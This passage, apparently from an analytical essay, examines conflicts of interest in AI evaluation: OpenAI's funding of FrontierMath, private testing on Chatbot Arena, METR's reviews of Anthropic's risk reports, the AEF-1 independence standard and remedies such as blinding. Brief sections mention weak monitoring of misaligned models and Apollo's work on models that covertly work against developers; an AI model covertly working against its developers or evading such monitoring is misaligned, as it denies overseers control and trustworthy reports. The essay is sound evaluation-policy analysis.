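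Random assignment is also harder. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the study area. Far fewer organisations can test a leading model for dangerous capabilities, and some of those specialise in a single field, such as hacking or biology. If only two teams are qualified, a developer can learn the habits of both.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In AI, a conflict of interest is easier to document than a bias, because proving bias requires showing that the result changed. A conflict of interest exists whenever someone has a reason to favor a particular result, even if they never do.

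FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, involves a clear conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at its core. OpenAI also has the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems and answers with anyone else.

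Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention the funding. The funding became public on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu as saying that they "should have pushed harder" for permission to be open about the partnership.

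Access to the problems would have made it easier for OpenAI to raise its score, even without training a model on the answers. Staff could have used the problems to choose a prompt, a scaffold or a token budget, which would have turned the test set into a development set. A competitor without access could not have done the same. The funding arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI did this or that its score was too high.

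The 50 reserved problems allow a partial check. If a model does much better on the other 250 than on these 50, its developer may have benefited from seeing the solutions. But with so few problems, only a large advantage would stand out. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, the standard deviation of the difference between its two scores would be about 6.7 points:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

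Chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 13 points. The check is also weaker because OpenAI receives the text of the reserved problems, so it could tune on them or pay mathematicians to solve them.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Evidence of bias is stronger for Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories.

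If a company can test several equally good versions of a model and keep the best score, luck inflates that score, just as it inflates the best score from 20 equally good prompts. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap.

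The effect grows with the number of submissions. If the margin is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of one score is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score, on average, about 21 points above the model's true level. This advantage would shrink if the site collected many more votes on the winning copy after the company chose it.

In practice, versions of a model differ, so a company can also select for traits that Chatbot Arena's voters happen to like. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them.

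Private testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

These experiments show that the site's policy could bias scores, but not how much Meta gained, because the researchers could not see the scores of its private versions. Their simulations don't settle the size of the gain either. The paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which cannot both be true of the same simulation. Eight of the 13 researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. Anyone with access to the site could check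 their main finding by submitting identical copies of another model.

On a danger test, a developer could use the same method in reverse. Suppose it runs a model in five equally suitable setups, and the scores vary by chance and setup with a standard deviation of five points. The lowest of the five will be about six points below the average. If the developer publishes only that result, even with a full and accurate description of the setup, a reader can't know about the other four.

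### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can also influence a conclusion by deciding which evidence outsiders see. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who had read an internal version of the report, gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

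Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

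A reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security or commercial reasons rather than to look better, but the effect on the reader is the same. The review concerned a written argument about risk, so it is not evidence that anyone elicited a model too weakly.

METR's position shows the pressure on an evaluator that depends on access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says that it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR can evidently criticise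 a company it relies on for information, but nobody can observe what it would have written if it did not need that company's cooperation.

A developer's right to veto reviews can also distort the public record, even if every reviewer is honest. If 40% of all reviews criticise the developer and the developer blocks half of those, only 25% of the published reviews will be critical. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many reviews the developer had blocked.

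### Measuring the effect on elicited scores

The Gujarat experiment measured how incentives changed auditors' reports. None of the AI cases includes the equivalent test for elicitation, a comparison of the scores that similar teams get from the same model under different incentives.

An experiment could follow the Gujarat design. Researchers would recruit teams, have a developer choose and pay half of them, and pay the others from a central fund. All the teams would then run the same danger test. The main obstacle is that teams' scores would also differ for other reasons. If the scores have a standard deviation of five points, the experiment would need about 44 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, which is probably more than the field could supply.

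Fewer teams would be enough if each worked under both arrangements, as some of the Gujarat auditors did. Every team would test two models, and a coin toss would determine which test the developer paid for. A team's general skill would affect both of its scores and largely cancel out in the difference between them. If the remaining variation had a standard deviation of three points per score, 16 teams would give the same chance of detecting the effect.

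A cheaper study could isolate one of the choices by asking people to label each failure in the same set of transcripts as real or spurious. Researchers would tell half of them that the developer was paying for the evaluation and the other half that a public fund was. If people labeled 30% of failures spurious when told a public fund was paying, but only 20% when told the developer was, about 290 labels per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Fifteen people per group could supply these by labeling 20 transcripts each, though the study would need more people if some were consistently stricter than others. It would not measure how incentives affect when evaluators stop tuning or which scaffold they report.

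## Whether independence rules remove the bias

Researchers have not yet measured how much payment or access changes elicited scores, but evaluators have already written rules to limit such influence. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems from outside the companies that build them, published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with a checklist. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

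### What the rules require

Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises these provisions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

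In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. The Forum replied with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such conditions. The table summarises what it asks for.

| Matter | Condition |
|---|---|
| Control | No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, and the evaluator has full editorial control |
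| Payment | No reward depends on the findings, the evaluator has no other significant business with AI companies, and its funding would survive an unflattering result |
| Access | The same as the company's own highly privileged employees have, except for sensitive customer data |
| Publication | Findings and evidence are public, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security |
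| Disclosure | The evaluator reports its conflicts of interest, its methods, its access and the terms of the work |
| Disagreement | Each company takes in several evaluators, who may say where they differ from one another and from staff |

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Leaders of several evaluation organisations also signed, and they stand to gain if companies adopt the idea.

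Of the letter's conditions, access affects elicitation most directly. A team with a senior employee's access could test the model without safeguards, fine-tune it, and ask the staff which scaffold suits it. The other conditions mostly limit an evaluator's reasons for wanting a particular score. They don't specify when to stop tuning, which failures to excuse, which scaffold to report or how many tokens to allow. In the earlier example, one model scored between 58% and 72% depending on those four choices. An evaluator could meet every condition and still report any score in that range.

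### Jobs, shares and relatives

Bak-Coleman first objects that the checklist question about employment covers only work done at the same time as the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a person who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

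It is hard to predict how a past job at the company would affect elicitation, because former employees may feel loyal to it or may have left after a quarrel. They may also know which prompts and tools suit its models, so excluding them could lower the score. A rule used by two American heart associations might help. Members of their guideline panels who have a conflict of interest may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former employee could suggest scaffolds while colleagues decided when to stop tuning and which failures were spurious. A pending job offer is a clearer problem, because the evaluator has a reason to please a future employer.

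Family ties are another gap. AEF-1 mentions shares held directly by a spouse, but Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gave his shares to his sister, which no specific question on the checklist would reveal. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might still cover the sister's shares, or a job offer, but the person with the conflict would have to decide whether it is relevant. A specific question would settle that.

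Bak-Coleman had raised the broadest objection a few days earlier, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The article traces how staff move among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members, and how wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that in turn fund evaluators. He objects to this structure and how it looks to the public, whatever anyone's intentions. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which led to the second article. There he objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

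A donor's shares in a developer probably affect a score less than a fee or a job offer would, because they influence the decision about when to stop tuning only indirectly. The direction of the effect is also unclear, since a donor with shares in a developer gains from a low score on a danger test, but a donor who gives money because AI seems dangerous may find a high score more persuasive. A stronger reason for concern is that several evaluators share the same donors. If this funding biases their scores in the same direction, readers will put too much trust in results on which the evaluators agree.

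### Future access as a lever

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive, and the best evidence for his point comes from METR itself.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could leave the exercise silently until it approved the release of its private information. METR also says its need for good working relationships affected lower-level judgments, such as which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

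METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice. But an evaluator who demands stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones will publish a report biased towards the company, even if every sentence in it is true. The same double standard would affect elicitation if an evaluator needed strong evidence to call a failure spurious, which raises the score, but little evidence to call it real.

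METR has also published criticism of a company it depends on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that concerned models automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Judging by the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations.

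### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tests both the rules and the objections. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

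One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. METR therefore revealed more than the checklist question required, and its answer of "No" to that question was literally correct. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman also quotes, sets a stricter test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would, because one person on such a small team may make a large share of the judgments.

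It is less clear which way the talks about a job would have pushed the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A finding of rapid progress could please investors and alarm regulators, so an evaluator who hoped for a job could not easily tell which finding would help them get it.

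The choice of analysis made a large difference even without a conflict of interest. METR's main estimate was that an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Two honest teams with the same access could therefore have reported that growth was slightly faster or nearly three times as fast.

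Other teams cannot check the choice, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Forum's letter accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, as long as the redaction process has a time limit. An assessment can therefore meet conditions for independence even if nobody outside can reproduce it.

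The access still gave the public information that no outsider could have worked out from the public report. Anthropic had stated publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

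Other critics doubt that METR could be independent of Anthropic under any terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

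Accountants check a company's books against settled rules. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the methods for measuring loss-of-control risk are unsettled. An AI evaluator therefore uses more judgment than an accountant, which makes a conflict of interest more harmful. But few people can elicit a model well, so a strict rule on social ties might exclude many of them.

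### Embedded evaluators at two companies

Anthropic widened METR's access before that assessment was finished. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and agrees that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

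OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Limited access can lower a danger score even if the assessor has no conflict of interest, because it leaves fewer ways to elicit the model's capabilities.

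Goodfire also illustrates Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors. AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor that competes with OpenAI would gain from an alarming result, while Goodfire has a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill. Readers cannot tell which influence is larger, or whether either matters.

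Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes narrowing the assessor's task so that the developer makes specific safety claims and the assessor tries to verify or falsify them. The paper concerns models that covertly work against their developers, but the same approach would suit capability tests. If a developer claims that no protocol within 40 hours of tuning gets the model above 70%, an assessor who reaches 73% within those limits has disproved the claim, whoever paid for the work. An assessor who stops after five hours without passing 70% has shown very little, so the claim needs to set a minimum effort as well as a maximum.

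### How each remedy affects elicitation

Some proposals to protect evaluators change an evaluator's reasons to favor a particular result, while others change the choices through which that bias could affect the score.

| Remedy | Effect on reasons to lean | Effect on choices during elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Small | None, though readers can be more careful |
| Payment from a pool | Ends dependence on one company's fees, but not on its access | None |
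| Assignment by a third party | Stops a developer from picking a friendly team | None, unless the third party also sets the protocol |
| Second evaluator | Makes weak elicitation easier to expose | Shows how far the choices moved the score |
| Release of transcripts | Makes biased labels easier to expose | Lets outsiders redo the labels and scoring, but not try new protocols |
| Government testing | Ends dependence on fees, and on goodwill where the law guarantees access | None |
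| Blinding | Hides which result would please whom | Works for labels, but less well for tuning |

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. This would copy one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment, where a central pool paid the auditors. But if the companies' association decided which evaluators to fund, evaluators would still have a reason to please the industry as a whole.

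The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Such a body could also assign evaluators to developers. In the earlier example of five honest teams, a developer that hired the team with the lowest scores got a result eight points below the average. Random assignment would remove that bias, but the score would still depend on which team was drawn, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. To reduce that spread, the clearinghouse would also have to specify the token budget, the tuning limits and the failure rules.

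A second evaluator helps most if its biases are unrelated to the first one's. In the earlier example, an evaluator who leaned slightly towards low scores had an 8% chance of reporting that the model had reached a 68% threshold, and one without a lean had a 31% chance. If either report is enough to trigger safeguards, the chance is

- 16% with two evaluators who lean towards low scores and choose independently
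- 37% with one who leans and one who does not
- 53% with two who do not lean.

If the two evaluators made identical choices, perhaps because they had trained together, the second would add no information. The rule also makes false alarms more likely, since each extra evaluator is another chance for a high score. The developer could ask a third team to check the successes before acting on them.

Transcripts let outsiders check whether successes and failures were genuine, but they show how hard an evaluator tried only if the release includes the tuning runs. Full release is not always safe. UK AISI describes an article in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would withhold hazardous material, such as tasks on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. A second evaluator with secure access could read the withheld transcripts instead.

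Government institutes would not need a developer's goodwill if the law guaranteed them access. However, Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration in the United States has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Blinding acts directly on the evaluator's choices. The people who label failures don't need to know which company made the model, who is paying, or how close the score is to the threshold. Someone would first have to remove clues, such as the model's name, from the transcripts. Blinding the labelers would remove any bias from the decision about which failures to forgive, which accounts for three of the 14 points in the earlier example. Blinding helps less with tuning, because the people who improve a prompt have to see whether it worked.

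Under a stricter form of blinding, a neutral body keeps the questions secret from the developer, and the developer keeps the model's parameters secret from the evaluator. This prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, which OpenAI could in principle have done with most of FrontierMath. But the evaluator can't fine-tune the model freely, and the developer's staff can't suggest tools for tasks they have never seen, so this form of blinding suits a fixed procedure much better than an attempt to find the model's limit. Giving the developer and the evaluator a shared set of tuning tasks, and hiding only the test set, would recover some of the lost elicitation.

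### When companies do not respond

Even an accurate evaluation may have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about leading models and classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

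Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

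The study measured companies' responses, not the accuracy of the evaluations. A company may have ignored a finding because it was wrong. Companies may also have fixed problems without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of findings that led to a change could be well above 14%. Stephen Casper, one of the four authors, signed the Forum's letter, so he had already taken a public position in favour of stronger outside evaluation.

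A company's weak response to findings still affects elicitation, because evaluators who expect little to change have less reason to work carefully. Suppose an evaluator has finished 20 hours of tuning and thinks that 40 more would have a 20% chance of revealing a significant risk. If the company acts on 14% of such findings, the extra work has only a 2.8% chance of leading to a mitigation. If the company had to act on every confirmed finding, the chance would be 20%, about seven times as high. In both cases, the evaluator would spend the same 40 hours and risk the same damage to its relationship with the company.

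The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, remediation and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A duty to respond would make thorough elicitation more worthwhile, but it would also make an adverse finding more burdensome for the developer. The developer would then have more reason to choose a lenient evaluator or withhold access from a strict one.
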